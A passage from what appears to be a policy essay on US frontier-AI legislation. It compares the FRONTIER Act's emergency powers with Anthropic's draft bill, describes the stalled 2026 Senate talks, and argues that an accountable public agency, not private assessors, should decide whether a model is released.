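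The bill also tries to prevent the government from bypassing this procedure. It makes the emergency power the only lawful way to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could give a different ground. The Fable 5 letter cited military intelligence, so the clause might not have stopped it.

The verifiers' standard is also hard to apply, because they must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and outside assessors usually know little about the benefits. The Secretary's test is easier. The Secretary need only decide whether there is a present or impending risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident.

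Anthropic's draft uses similar thresholds but requires the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge first. This would protect developers from political orders, which Anthropic has good reason to want. But a judge may need days or weeks to understand the evidence while the model remains on sale. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

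The Senate negotiations had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). President Trump had said that existing powers were enough, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign a new law (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That is short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto, so any of these proposals would need his signature or substantial Republican support.

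### Who should hold a veto

A private assessor should not have the final say over whether a model is released. Whoever approves or refuses a model decides how much danger the public must accept, and voters cannot remove a testing firm that decides badly. Developers could also shop around for a lenient firm. The EU's rules on notified bodies limit this but do not prevent it, since the manufacturer still chooses which body assesses its product.

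It is also hard to hold a private assessor responsible for a mistake. Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Some protection is sensible, because a small non-profit could not pay for a disaster and might otherwise refuse the work. The government would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The threat of losing its licence may be enough to discipline an assessor that reports to a public authority, but it is too little for one that makes the decision alone.

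Private assessors have the advantage of being further from politics than a government agency is. A law could use this without giving them the veto, for example by forbidding the agency to block a model on technical grounds until an independent laboratory had confirmed the main finding. The agency could still issue a short provisional order in an emergency. With Fable 5, a laboratory could have checked within days whether weaker models already on sale could do the same things. If they could, the Secretary could still have decided that the risk was unacceptable, but would have had to explain why it was acceptable in the other models.

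The final decision should therefore belong to a public body that has to answer for it. The Commerce Department is a public body, but in June 2026 it blocked a model without a published standard, written reasons or a clear route of appeal. A law that gave it a veto should require all three, set a deadline, and let a court suspend an order within days when the developer has a strong case. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model has some of these features, since withdrawal normally follows an evaluation. The agency should also publish its reasons for approvals and the assessors' advice, so that the public can see when the agency has overruled a warning, as they could when the FDA approved aducanumab.

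Such a law would achieve little without money for staff and tests. An agency with a veto but only CAISI's present budget could still have to rely on the developer's claims for most of what it approved.
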